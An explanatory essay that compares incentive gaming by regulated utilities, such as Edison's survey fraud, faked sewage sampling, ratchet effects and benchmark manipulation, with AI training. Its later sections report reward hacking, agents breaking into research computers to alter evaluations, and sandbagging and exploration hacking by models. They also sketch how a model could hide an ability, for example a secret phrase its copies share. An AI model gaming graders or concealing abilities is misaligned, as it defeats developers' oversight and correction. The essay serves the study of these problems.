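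The finding does not show whether the models misjudged their results or misrepresented them. The Commission did not need to settle that question about Edison, because it asked whether the company knew or should have known that its figures were wrong. If an overstated report earns a higher score, the immediate effect of training is to make such reports more likely, whether or not the model could have detected the error.

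## Checking the figures and punishing false ones

On 11 March 2003, more than six years after Edison's formula took effect, a senior vice president of the company received an anonymous letter alleging that planners were giving the survey firm wrong telephone numbers and that managers knew. Edison's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter, in November, alleged that managers had implicitly told planners to do it and that senior executives were aware. This time Edison hired outside lawyers. The company took its first findings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in March 2004, and by the end of April investigators had interviewed about 258 employees.

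Some people at Edison had known much earlier. Dale Schull, a vice president, told the lawyers that he had heard of planners changing numbers and was sure every planner had done it at some point, but he had never reported it to his superior. Internal auditors knew the injury counts were unreliable throughout the seven years in which Edison claimed safety rewards. According to the CPUC, 62 percent of employees said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour. Robert Barnett, the judge who heard the case for the Commission, wrote that without a whistleblower the cheating "might be continuing today" (Los Angeles Times, *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*).

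Ofwat formally began investigating Southern Water in June 2017, when it sent the company a detailed request for information that set out its concerns. Staff had been faking no-flow visits since 2010.

### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose cheating brings a company a gain of g, and the regulator discovers it with probability p. The company then repays g and pays a fine of F on top. On average, cheating earns

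(1 − p) × g − p × F

which is a loss only if p is greater than g/(g + F). If F is zero, cheating can never lose money, because the worst outcome is giving back what the company should not have had. The table applies the condition to both companies. For Southern Water, F combines the £3 million penalty with the compensation it paid customers beyond the £91.2 million.

| Case | Gain, g | Further payment, F | Discovery must be likelier than |
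|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, rewards received | $48m | $30m | 62% |
| Edison, including money for staff bonuses | $80.7m | $30m | 73% |
| Edison, rewards received, with the largest fine proposed | $48m | $102.2m | 32% |
| Southern Water | £91.2m | £34.7m | 72% |

These probabilities apply to a whole scheme. If discovery at any time exposes all seven years, a 13 percent chance each year gives about a 62 percent chance overall. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery at Edison, but Schull thought planners knew that cheating was hard to detect. Ofwat described Southern Water's package as the biggest it had ever imposed relative to the size of the business, yet a company that put its chance of discovery at 50 percent would still have expected to gain from false reporting.

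The Commission did not do this calculation. It compared Edison's fine with fines in earlier cases and with the company's income (the fine was less than 4 percent of it). The closest precedent, according to the CPUC, was a $15 million fine on the telephone company Pacific Bell for overcharging customers by $34 million, which implies a threshold of 70 percent. Following precedent treats companies consistently, but it does not account for how easy the offence was to hide. Pacific Bell's wrong charges appeared on customers' bills, but Edison's customers could not see who was missing from a survey.

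The calculation leaves out criminal fines, which Ofwat's decision did not cover, and damage to a company's reputation. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Edison gave bonuses to managers whose employees met survey goals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Scale of Faked Data Seen at Edison*, so a manager could gain from a scheme that shareholders could expect to lose money on. The personal risk was also small. Edison's investigation concluded that at least 36 people in the planning organisation had deliberately cheated, and the company dismissed one employee, suspended seven, reprimanded eleven and sent five for counselling.

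Utility Week's *Breakdown* reports that Southern Water had already been fined £20.3 million in February 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer service data. The faked visits began two years later. They involved different figures and perhaps different people, but the fine had evidently not led the company to build controls that would stop its staff from falsifying other data.

### Taking the measurement away from the company

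Edison's survey firm was independent, but it got the list of jobs and the telephone numbers from Edison. To prevent this kind of cheating, an outside body has to take the measurement and also choose what to measure and when.

England plans to move in that direction by ending operator self-monitoring, the sampling programme that Southern Water exploited. Critics say the companies are marking their own homework. Water UK, the companies' trade body, objects in *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring* that this description simplifies a tightly defined set of rules, but accepts that the public rejects the idea. In April, Water Briefing (2026) quoted Water UK as saying that self-monitoring "must be scrapped" whatever its efficiencies.

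Emma Hardy, a junior environment minister, set out the government's plans in written answers to Parliament. In *Water* (Hardy, 2026), on 19 March, she said the government was working with regulators on how to move to an open, independently verified system. A week later, in *Water Companies* (Hardy, 2026), she said more inspections, some unannounced, would allow deeper independent audits. On 19 May she said the government was ending self-monitoring and would introduce "Open Monitoring", with data that anyone could inspect.

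Although published data can still be false, a public record of the flow at each works could have shown that it stopped on sampling days, a pattern that no single visit would reveal.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee asked for robust third-party verification of the data companies supply, and for all of it to be public. The EFRA Committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) also explains that the MPs oppose larger fines because they had heard evidence that a heavily fined company finds it harder to pay for improvements that would reduce pollution. If F cannot rise, deterrence has to come from a higher p or a different kind of punishment. The committee wants both better monitoring and a real threat of special administration. An administrator would temporarily run a failing company and might find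 it new owners, which would hurt the current owners without taking money from the sewage works.

None of this is in place yet. According to the EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the government had yet to publish its transition plan or present a Water Bill. The committee asked for the new framework by 2030.

### Audits, cross-checks and missing results

A regulator who can't measure everything can check a random sample of the company's records. Suppose planners at Edison had hidden 7 percent of their jobs, which in the earlier example earned about $2.5 million a year. An auditor who picked 14 jobs at random and traced the real customers would have had a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false number. With 40 jobs, the chance rises to 95 percent.

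A single wrong number is weak evidence of cheating, because people make typing errors. But suppose honest mistakes affect 3 percent of records and cheating affects another 7 percent. In a sample of 400, the auditor would expect about 12 bad records from an honest office and 40 from a cheating one, a difference far too large to be chance. That sample would have covered fewer than one in 200 of the jobs on Edison's list for 2002. The audit would still have missed the planners who named the ditch digger as the customer, because his number was genuine.

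Comparing related figures takes even less work. By mid-2002 Edison's managers knew that the survey firm was rejecting more than a third of the planning department's telephone numbers. Satisfaction had also risen after half the planners retired, and the company reported fewer cuts and bruises than serious injuries. Any of these might have prompted a closer look.

But a suspicious figure can have an innocent explanation. Edison reviewed the rejected records and attributed most of them to causes such as incompatible computer systems and jobs the company had ordered itself.

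| Year | Rejected records | Explained by Edison | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11,025 | 7,933 | 3,092 |
| 2001 | 15,076 | 10,258 | 4,818 |
| 2002 | 27,330 | 19,636 | 7,694 |
| 2003 | 34,767 | 32,159 | 2,608 |

The Commission was unconvinced because planners had described exactly how they got numbers rejected. The last column gives the Commission's view some support. Unexplained rejections fell by two-thirds in 2003, the year of the two letters, even though total rejections rose. Planners may have become more careful once auditors were asking questions, but better record-keeping could also explain the drop.

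Regulators need a rule for missing results. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 customers were satisfied and staff made 20 of the angriest unreachable. If the regulator counts unreachable customers as dissatisfied, the score stays at 60 percent and the staff gain nothing. But the same rule can penalize an honest company, whose score would drop to 50 percent if ten satisfied customers happened to be on holiday.

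The rule therefore has to distinguish gaps that the company can prevent from gaps that it can't. Edison's survey firm didn't contact most customers on the list because it needed no more interviews, so missing interviews shouldn't all count as failures. But it would have made sense to count every unusable telephone number as a failure, and doing so would have given Edison a strong reason to repair its computer systems. If a small sewage works has no flow at midday, an inspector could return unannounced and record a failure only after several dry visits.

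Regulators can also drop a figure they can't check. Edison's safety incentive for 2004 and 2005 counted only injuries more serious than first-aid cases, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009). In that settlement, Edison agreed not to propose new rewards for customer satisfaction or employee safety until the end of the rate-case cycle that began with its 2015 case.

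### Whistleblowers and leniency

An insider can reveal what an auditor would struggle to find, such as a manager's hint at a staff meeting. The Commission gave extra weight to planners who admitted their own misconduct, because they had risked their jobs and promotions. It did not compensate whistleblowers in the Edison case, but said it might consider making compensation a condition of future incentive schemes. Protecting or paying informants raises p in the deterrence calculation without a larger fine.

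Leniency encourages companies to report their own misconduct. Barnett thought the facts warranted a fine of $102 million, but proposed $40 million because Edison had cooperated so well after the fraud came to light. The Commission lowered the fine to $30 million, explaining that ignoring cooperation would discourage other companies from reporting themselves.

If a company has gained $48 million and then learns that its staff cheated, it can say nothing and risk a $102 million fine, or report itself, repay the money and pay another $30 million.

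| Chance of discovery | Average result of silence | Result of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$72m | −$30m |
| 50% | −$27m | −$30m |
| 30% | +$3m | −$30m |

If the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the company does better to stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine, because confessing would still mean giving back the $48 million. Leniency works only where discovery is already fairly likely. It also weakens deterrence, because a company that counts on the discount before it starts cheating faces a fine of $30 million instead of $102 million, and the chance of discovery needed to deter it rises from 32 to 62 percent.

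Edison went to the Commission after two letters had made discovery much more likely, so it may have needed little encouragement to be honest about the survey. It seems to have done more to earn the discount by also reviewing its injury records, which neither letter had mentioned, and handing over what it found.

### Graders a model cannot reach

A developer can check every attempt a model makes at a programming task, which no regulator could afford to do for every power cut or sewage sample. The tests should run on a separate computer that the model cannot control, and the developer should count any test that doesn't finish as failed, so that code that stops the test program early earns nothing. This rule is less harsh for software than for sewage works, because the developer can easily rerun a test to see whether a crash was an accident. But the model must not be able to break into the separate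 computer. The OpenAI agents that changed evaluation settings in July 2026 had first broken into the company's research computers.

Human review costs more, so a developer can review only a sample of answers, and the deterrence condition applies again. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, because the model solves one problem in five, while a faked solution earns 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if a reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch a share p of fakes, faking earns 1 − 2p on average, so training favours faking when p is below 40 percent. With a penalty of −9, that threshold falls to 8 percent.

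A developer can set the penalty as high as it likes, because the penalty doesn't use up money needed for repairs, as a fine on a utility can. But a heavier penalty makes each false accusation do more damage. If reviewers wrongly accuse 2 percent of honest attempts, the −9 penalty cuts the average reward for honest work from 0.2 to about 0.02.

Hidden tests resemble an unannounced inspection. One experiment in *hacktrace* (2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter model programming problems, each with one visible test and further hidden ones. The model is rewarded for passing the visible test, with a small deduction for long code. The researchers classify it as hacking if its visible pass rate exceeds its hidden pass rate by more than 30 percentage points, for example 80 percent against 40 percent. They add that a smaller gap does not show that the model is honest in any deeper sense.

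A hidden measure reveals a problem but does not correct it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave models tasks with an observed reward and a separate safety score that the models could not see. Training reliably raised the observed reward but did not improve the safety score, and sometimes lowered it. The developer has to act on the hidden result, for instance by rejecting the model. If the developer instead adds the hidden tests to the reward, it needs new hidden tests to find out how the model behaves where the reward does not measure its behavior.

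### Rewarding honest confessions

A company that reports itself has to give back what it gained, so leniency fails to encourage self-reporting when discovery is unlikely. An AI developer can avoid this problem by scoring a model's self-report separately and letting the model keep its reward for the task.

OpenAI researchers tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). They had GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, answer a request and then write a confession stating which instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed them, and any uncertainties. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted affected the score of its original answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

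That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, a figure of 4.4 percent would mean that it concealed more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. The researchers also found that training made confessions only modestly more honest. A model can confess only to what it can recognise, so a confession would not reveal an error that the model had overlooked.

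Honesty learned on easy questions can carry over to harder ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In both versions, the model then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks that included an instruction it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite much higher prices.

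When Li and colleagues questioned the original model, it always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and when it had none, it falsely claimed one in at most 1 percent of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. The secret objectives came from written instructions, so the experiment does not test whether a model would admit to a habit picked up in training. The trained model also carried out its secret objectives about as often as the original model did.

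A regulator could hardly accept that result. If Edison had kept its $48 million in return for admitting the fraud, other companies would have had good reason to commit the same fraud. But an honest account of continued cheating is still useful to an AI developer, because it shows which tests to repair before the next training run.

Using the confession as a penalty as well brings back the obstacle that OpenAI's design removed, because an admission again lowers the model's reward. *hacktrace* includes experiments with such a penalty, deducting from the reward in proportion to a self-report probability that separated hacked from honest solutions very accurately on held-out examples. Penalising whatever a monitor flags can teach a model to conceal its behaviour instead of changing it.

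## Targets that tighten after success

A company that reports every figure truthfully can still conceal how much better it could have done. It has a reason to do so if the regulator bases the next period's targets on this period's results. Economists call that practice a ratchet. The ratchet effect occurs when the company responds by holding back performance now to avoid harder targets later.

Regulators need the ratchet to pass savings on to customers. Under a price cap, bills fall only when a price review lowers the allowance to match the company's reduced costs. Joskow treats the ratchet as a normal part of American plans. Quality targets need resetting too. Edison's satisfaction benchmark rose from 64 to 69 percent, and the Italian regulator replaced its targets for power cuts once they had become too easy. If a regulator never tightens a target, it keeps paying for the same improvement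 forever, but tightening immediately leaves the company with almost no reason to improve.

### Why an efficient firm hides its ability

Economists first studied the problem in centrally planned economies, where planners raised a factory's target after a good year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a factory that weighs a bonus today against more ambitious targets later. In a simple version, the factory earns a bonus of b for each unit above its target, and the next target rises by a share λ of the excess. An extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the factory discounts future money at a rate r, the extra unit is worth

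b × r/(r + λ)

With r at 10 percent and λ at 20 percent, the effective incentive is a third of the bonus. If the target rises by the whole excess, the incentive falls to about an eleventh of the bonus. The ratchet therefore weakens the incentive even though the stated bonus stays the same.

In Weitzman's model, the factory knows in advance how the planner will revise the target. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole assumed instead that the planner makes no promise and does whatever seems best after seeing the first year's results.

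In a numerical example of their model, the planner pays a factory £10 per unit and charges it a fixed fee. Making y units costs £y²/2 in an inefficient factory and £y²/4 in an efficient one, and only the managers know which kind they run. The inefficient factory makes 10 units and the efficient one 20, because beyond that another unit would cost more than £10. With a fee of £50, the inefficient factory breaks even.

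| Efficient factory's output, year 1 | Profit, year 1 | Fee, year 2 | Profit, year 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | £50 | £100 | £0 | £50 |
| 10 units | £25 | £50 | £50 | £75 |

If the factory makes 20 units, the planner learns that it is efficient and raises the fee to take the whole profit. By making only 10, the factory gives up £25 in the first year and gains £50 in the second. A planner who suspects this will offer a lower rate per unit in the second year, but the factory still gains by hiding its efficiency as long as it earns more than £25 that year.

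The planner can get the efficient factory to reveal itself by paying more at the start. At £15 per unit, with the fee adjusted to match, hiding its efficiency would cost the factory about £56. But if the goods are worth only £10 each, both factories would make units that cost more to produce than they are worth. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner may even do best by offering first-year terms that only an efficient factory would accept, leaving an inefficient one idle. A regulator can't risk leaving a city's only electricity supplier idle.

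Tirole and Laffont (1988) brought the model closer to utility regulation. Their principal observes the agent's cost or profit but not its effort, and the agent can refuse the new terms and leave. When ability can take any value within a range, no first-period scheme gets every type of agent to reveal its ability.

### Promising not to tighten

A planner that can make a binding promise never does worse than one that can't, because it can promise whatever it would have done anyway. In the example, a promise to keep the fee at £50 would get 20 units from the efficient factory in both years. The promise can still allow tightening. Freixas and colleagues cite work by Holmström showing that a revision rule announced in advance does better than a target that never changes.

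They suggest several reasons why planners seldom commit themselves. A planner who is free to design the scheme is also free to change it, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Writing long-term plans for many firms is expensive. The planner may also learn about the firm from another source, and to make a complete promise, it would have to specify in advance how it would use that information.

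American regulators also face a legal obstacle. Joskow notes that under state laws and decades of decisions, customers should not pay significantly more than reasonable costs. Once a company has shown it can run its network for £80 million, a commission would struggle to defend a promise to let it keep charging customers £100 million.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people learn to hide their ability. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999), Chinese students and experienced Chinese managers played the parts of firms and planners. They moved only gradually, and never completely, towards the outcome in which efficient firms produce as little as inefficient ones. Multiplying the payments by five made participants more strategic from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers had the same effect, but mainly on the real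 managers, who had faced the situation at work.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an employment experiment when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. The result without competition is more relevant to utilities, because an electricity company can't move its cables to another regulator the way a good worker can take a proven ability to another employer.

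Outside the laboratory, some employers seem to avoid the problem. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys of managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019, to test whether good performance made their next targets feel harder. Good performance was associated with targets that felt easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. Employers may be letting successful managers keep part of the benefit, although the surveys recorded how hard managers felt their targets were, which may differ from how hard they actually were.

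### Saving in year 1 or year 5

Price reviews affect when a company saves as well as how much. Suppose a company finds a way to save £1 million a year permanently, and its regulator resets the allowance to actual costs every five years. The table shows how long the company keeps the saving and what share of the saving's total value it keeps, if money is worth 6 percent less for each year it is delayed.

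| Year the saving starts | Years kept | Share of value kept | Years kept with a rolling carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 21% | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16% | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 11% | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6% | 5 |

A company that discovers the saving in year 5 gets £1 million if it acts at once and £5 million if it waits until year 6. The delay costs customers £5 million, because their bills fall in year 11 instead of year 6. The company can also gain by spending too much just before a review. If the regulator bases the next allowance on costs in year 5, spending an unnecessary £1 million that year raises the allowance by £1 million in each of the next five years.

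Electricity distributors in Chile behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found that costs fell after Chile introduced price caps, but that from 1989 the reductions reversed every four years, at each review. They measured reported costs divided by revenue, a ratio that also rises when revenue falls, so the pattern alone does not prove that companies were timing their costs to the reviews.

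Share prices provided a second test. When a company reported costs higher than a simple forecast would predict, its shares usually did worse than expected, but during review periods they did better. Investors apparently expected high costs during a review to lead to higher prices for customers. The effects weakened over time, and the data can't easily separate companies that postponed real savings from companies that padded their accounts.

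A rolling carry-over removes the reason to wait by letting the company keep each saving for the same number of years, whenever it is made. If the saving starts in year 4, the company keeps it in years 4 and 5. The review then lowers the allowance, but the regulator adds back £1 million in each of years 6, 7 and 8. Overspending is treated the same way, which removes the gain from padding. For the unnecessary £1 million spent in year 5, the regulator deducts £1 million in each of years 6 to 9. Together with the original spending, these deductions cancel the £5 million gain from the higher allowance.

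Under the carry-over, the regulator makes a promise narrow enough to keep. It still tightens targets, but on a schedule the company knows in advance.

Under such a scheme, Australia's electricity networks keep savings in operating costs for six years, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Review of incentive schemes for networks* (2023). The regulator estimated in 2013 that customers received about 70 percent of the value of a permanent saving, and it now puts their share at about 80 percent. The networks' incentive weakened because rates of return fell, although the rule stayed the same. The first six years of a permanent saving make up 30 percent of its value at a discount rate of 6 percent, but 20 percent at a rate of 3.8 percent.

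Operating costs per customer have fallen by 30 percent since 2011–12, and the regulator credits the scheme with part of this. The figure compares costs before and after, without comparing them to those of networks outside the scheme. It also doesn't show whether the scheme changed when networks made savings, which would require comparing savings made early and late in each review period. British regulators have used carry-overs too, but there seems to be no good evidence there either on whether they changed the timing of savings.

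Consumer groups doubt that the Australian payments are worth the money. The carry-over and the schemes for investment and service quality together added up to 2 percent to the networks' revenue over five years, or A$1.2 billion. PIAC's *Submission to the AER Review of Incentive Schemes for Regulated Networks* (2023) argues that the schemes have overpaid companies across the industry for average or below-average efficiency. A carry-over pays the same whether a company made a real saving or the forecast was too high. For operating costs, the Australian Energy Regulator limits this risk by starting each forecast from what the company actually spent. Investment is harder to forecast because large projects don't repeat. The first forecasts after 2013 exceeded actual investment by around 18 percent, though the gap has since narrowed to 7 percent. A regulator can also base a company's next target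 on other companies' results, so that the company's own success doesn't tighten it.

### When a model could have a reason to hold back

AI developers routinely tighten targets. A curriculum gives a model harder problems once it can solve the easy ones. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so the standard rises automatically as the model improves.

Neither practice normally produces a ratchet effect. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and does not penalize them for lower scores on the harder problems that follow. In Weitzman's formula, this is like a factory with an extremely high discount rate r, for which an extra unit of output is worth the full bonus.

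A developer could create a ratchet by accident, though, with a reward that covers a long task. For example, an agent might run a simulated warehouse for ten weeks and earn a point for each week it meets its quota. The quota starts at 50 orders and is always 10 percent above the agent's best week so far. An agent able to fill 100 orders a week earns only one point if it works at full capacity in the first week, because the quota then jumps to 110. It earns eight points if it fills exactly its quota each week for as long as it can. Training on the total would favour holding back, even in an agent with no goals beyond the task. Fixing all ten quotas in advance would remove the problem.

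When each task is rewarded separately, a model would need its own reasons to hold back. It would have to foresee what good results lead to, care about those consequences, and keep underperforming despite training that rewards success. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list of requirements. The model must recognise that it is in training, tend to think strategically about that, be able to form a workable plan, follow it consistently, and withstand the training itself.

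Such a model may be trying to avoid something other than a harder target. Jang and colleagues consider a model that hides a dangerous ability so that developers won't add safeguards, retrain it or decide not to release it. It might also hide a useful ability, such as skill at safety research, that could help developers detect its misbehaviour.

A developer could promise the model that revealing an ability will have no consequences, but this promise is even less credible than a planner's, because the model cannot enforce it and a developer who discovers that a model can help make biological weapons ought to act on that.

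Current models already meet some of the conditions. Jang and colleagues found that leading models, given enough information about their training, sometimes reasoned explicitly about avoiding the behaviour that training would reinforce. They did so more often when they got the information from their environment than from their instructions. The models were better at this reasoning than at acting on it.

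### Underperformance that survives training

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Reinforcement learning may fail to remove it, even though better answers score higher, because training can only reinforce what a model tries. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, all the scores are equal and the group provides no signal about how to succeed. Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model exploits this by strategically changing what it tries during training.

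A model has to be extremely consistent for this to work. In a training run with 10,000 questions and eight answers to each, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will produce about 80 good answers, and training will reinforce them. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the run has only about an 8 percent chance of containing any good answers.

Jang and colleagues showed that models can be that consistent, at least when trained to be. They taught models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. The models resisted this retraining while still doing well on related tasks. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, reinforcement learning mostly recovered hidden abilities, but those models had learned to imitate a weaker model instead of following a deliberate strategy.

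Monitors detected the underperformance, both when they could read the models' reasoning and when they saw only the models' actions. Adding random noise to the models' parameters also revealed it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, quickly restored the missing abilities. This method doesn't depend on which answers the model tries, because someone else supplies the examples.

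The examples can come from a weak model rather than an expert. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on mathematics, science and programming. They trained a model to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, then tried to recover its ability using much weaker models. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, often because the model learned to fool its weak supervisor. Fine-tuning on only ten verified answers recovered between 83 and 99 percent of the model's performance. Fine-tuning on a weak model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, recovered between 88 and 99 percent, probably because fine-tuning got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reinforce.

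That success depended on the model not being able to tell training from real use. When it could, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88 to 36 percent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent in science. Some models learned to answer correctly in training but kept underperforming outside it. The Decoder adds that models are getting better at recognising tests, so it may become harder to keep them from telling the two apart. In both experiments, researchers deliberately created the behaviour, and a habit that a model developed by itself might be harder to remove.

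Developers have reason to be optimistic about tasks whose results they can check. If the model already has the ability, a small change to its parameters should bring it out, and the check supplies a score to train on. This reasoning is weakest for tasks that the developer can check but not perform, such as breaking into a computer that no human expert can break into. If the model only shows failed attempts, the developer has no success to reinforce and no example to supply. The two experiments support this, since reinforcement learning struggled until someone provided examples.

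Even then, holding back is risky for the model. It has to be confident that nobody else can do the task, including other AI models the developer might ask. If it is wrong, the developer can compare its failure with a working solution, conclude that it may be underperforming, and train it on that solution.

The model would run little risk with a task that only it could perform, such as stating a secret phrase that its copies use to recognise one another. A developer could easily check whether another copy responded to the phrase but could not write an example answer. The model could keep its chance of saying the phrase close to zero throughout training.

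## Comparing firms with one another

If a regulator sets a company's allowance from other companies' costs, the company can cut its own costs without tightening its next target. This approach is called yardstick competition, and its modern form comes from *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985). The paper models a regulator who pays each of several identical monopolies according to the others' costs. In equilibrium, every monopoly cuts its costs exactly as far as is worthwhile for society.

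### Paying each firm what the others spend

CPB's *Yardstick competition* (2000), a study by the Dutch government's economic research bureau, describes the rule. For each real firm, the regulator imagines a shadow firm whose cost is the average of all the other firms' costs, and the real firm receives that amount. The table shows three companies in an ordinary year and in a year when a shock, such as a rise in the price of copper, adds £20 million to each company's costs.

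| Company | Cost | Allowance | Company keeps | Cost after shock | Allowance after shock | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90m | £105m | £15m | £110m | £125m | £15m |
| B | £100m | £100m | £0 | £120m | £120m | £0 |
| C | £110m | £95m | −£15m | £130m | £115m | −£15m |

If A saves another £10 million, its allowance stays at £105 million and it keeps the whole saving. Incentive strength is therefore 1, as under a price cap, but the regulator doesn't have to guess in advance what a network ought to cost. In Laffont and Tirole's trade-off, a strong incentive was expensive because the regulator had to allow for the possibility that costs were high. Here the other companies' costs remove the part of that uncertainty that all the companies share.

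Many regulators use the average of all the companies instead, including the one whose allowance they are setting. A's saving of £10 million would then lower its own allowance by £3.3 million. With n companies of equal weight, incentive strength falls to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three companies and 0.94 for sixteen.

Protecting firms from shared shocks also weakens their incentive to develop improvements that other firms can copy. Suppose A develops a technique that saves £10 million a year, and B and C copy it. Their costs fall to £80 million, £90 million and £100 million respectively, so A's allowance falls to £95 million and it keeps £15 million, exactly as before. A has gained nothing from the invention, and if the research was expensive, it has lost money. CPB lists underinvestment in things that benefit a whole industry among the side effects of yardstick competition.

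C's loss is harder to judge. If C is badly run, the scheme is meant to make it lose money, and a regulator who refunds the loss has gone back to cost-of-service regulation. But C may serve an area that costs more to serve. The scheme works as intended only if the companies are comparable, report their costs honestly and don't collude.

### Adjusting for hills and long pipes

Shleifer's rule extends to companies that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences. In practice, the regulator builds a statistical model of how costs depend on conditions such as the number of customers, then compares each company's spending with the model's prediction for that company's conditions. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) proposed such models for the 2024 price review, covering water supply, wastewater, sewage sludge and household customer service.

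Suppose that, in a cost model, a water company's yearly costs rise by £50 for each property it serves and £5,000 for each kilometre of pipe. A company with a million properties and 10,000 kilometres of pipe has a predicted cost of £100 million. Ofwat expects companies to catch up with the upper quartile, the level of efficiency that only the best quarter of companies reach. If a company at that level spends 96 percent of its predicted cost, the first company's allowance is £96 million. If the first company has been spending £105 million, it has to save £9 million or bear the loss.

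Now suppose the company's territory is hilly, and pumping water uphill costs it £6 million that the model does not cover. Two-thirds of its apparent inefficiency is then due to geography. Ofwat could add a variable for pumping, but only 16 companies are available for comparison, and a model with enough variables can account for every difference between them, including those caused by bad management. Extra years of data help less than they seem to, because the terrain stays the same. Companies can also claim an adjustment for special circumstances, but none has a reason to report that its territory is unusually cheap to serve.

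Five companies disputed the 2024 review before the CMA, Britain's competition authority, while ten others accepted it in full, according to the CMA's *PR24 Final determinations summary* (2026). Their main objections included the choice of variables, the accuracy of the predictions and the upper-quartile target, according to the CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper*. The five also disagreed with Ofwat about new investment. Ofwat's *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025) criticises Southern Water for wanting to give less weight to the past costs of connecting water supplies, and Wessex Water for wanting the same for phosphorus removal.

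The CMA built its own models using LASSO, a statistical method that selects variables automatically. These produced lower allowances for the companies than Ofwat's models had. Ofwat supported the method but asked the CMA to correct a coding mistake. Water UK called the reliance on such models "faith-based", a complaint that an independent review of the industry had also made in 2025. The two authorities benchmarked the same industry and arrived at different figures, so a company's gain or loss depends partly on which model the regulator chooses.

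The consultancy Oxera (2018) notes that companies' costs still differed after two decades of yardstick regulation, for example in electricity distribution, although observers might have expected them to converge. The incentive may have been too weak, but the gaps would also persist if some of the measured inefficiency was really something else. Regulators have generally kept their benchmarks anyway, arguing that the benchmarks push the best companies to improve further.

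### How companies game a benchmark

Norway and the Netherlands compared their electricity networks by data envelopment analysis, which needs no assumption about how costs depend on conditions. For each company, the method finds the lowest-cost mixture of other companies that delivers at least as much of every output, such as electricity, connections and length of line. If a company spends £20 million and that mixture would cost £14 million, the company's efficiency score is 70 percent. Companies that no mixture can beat score 100 percent and form the frontier. Because the method does not allow for chance, an error in one frontier company's figures changes the score of every company measured against it.

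Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, surveyed eight electricity regulators that used frontier methods. All eight had seen possible gaming through cost shifting, for example between a company's electricity and gas businesses, and attempts by companies to influence the method itself. Two reported concerns about mergers. Jamasb and colleagues caution that deciding what counts as gaming takes judgement, since most of it is legal.

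They then simulated some of these tactics with data on 28 utilities in the northeastern United States. The simulated regulator compared operating costs and gave each company five years to reach its efficient level, with required cuts of at most 8 percent a year, a limit borrowed from the Dutch scheme. (Everyone also had to find a further 1 percent a year.)

| Tactic | Efficiency score | Change in allowed operating costs over five years |
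|---|---|---|
| Mid-ranking company raises its costs by 10% before the review | 68% → 61% | +8.7% |
| Frontier company does the same | 100% → 100% | +10.0% |
| Very inefficient company does the same | 38% → 35% | +10.1% |
| Mid-ranking company merges with a frontier company | 92% together | +10.1% together |

Under Shleifer's rule, a company would gain nothing by raising its own costs. The mid-ranking company's efficient cost stayed at about $64 million, because its score fell as its costs rose. But its allowance started from its own costs and moved only gradually towards the benchmark, so an extra $9.5 million of spending in one year brought in $32 million over the next five. The very inefficient company was already at the 8 percent limit, so a worse score couldn't hurt it. For the frontier company, its own cost was the benchmark. Regulators have a good reason to phase in cuts, since a company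 can't halve its costs overnight, but each year of transition ties the allowance to the company's own figures again.

The merger raised the two companies' combined allowance by $59 million without any real saving. It also removed the frontier company as a separate part of the standard for other companies, so a third company's score rose from 58 to 67 percent although it had done nothing. Ofgem estimated that each merger of British electricity distributors cost it £32 million in lost information, and it reduced the merged company's revenue by that amount over five years.

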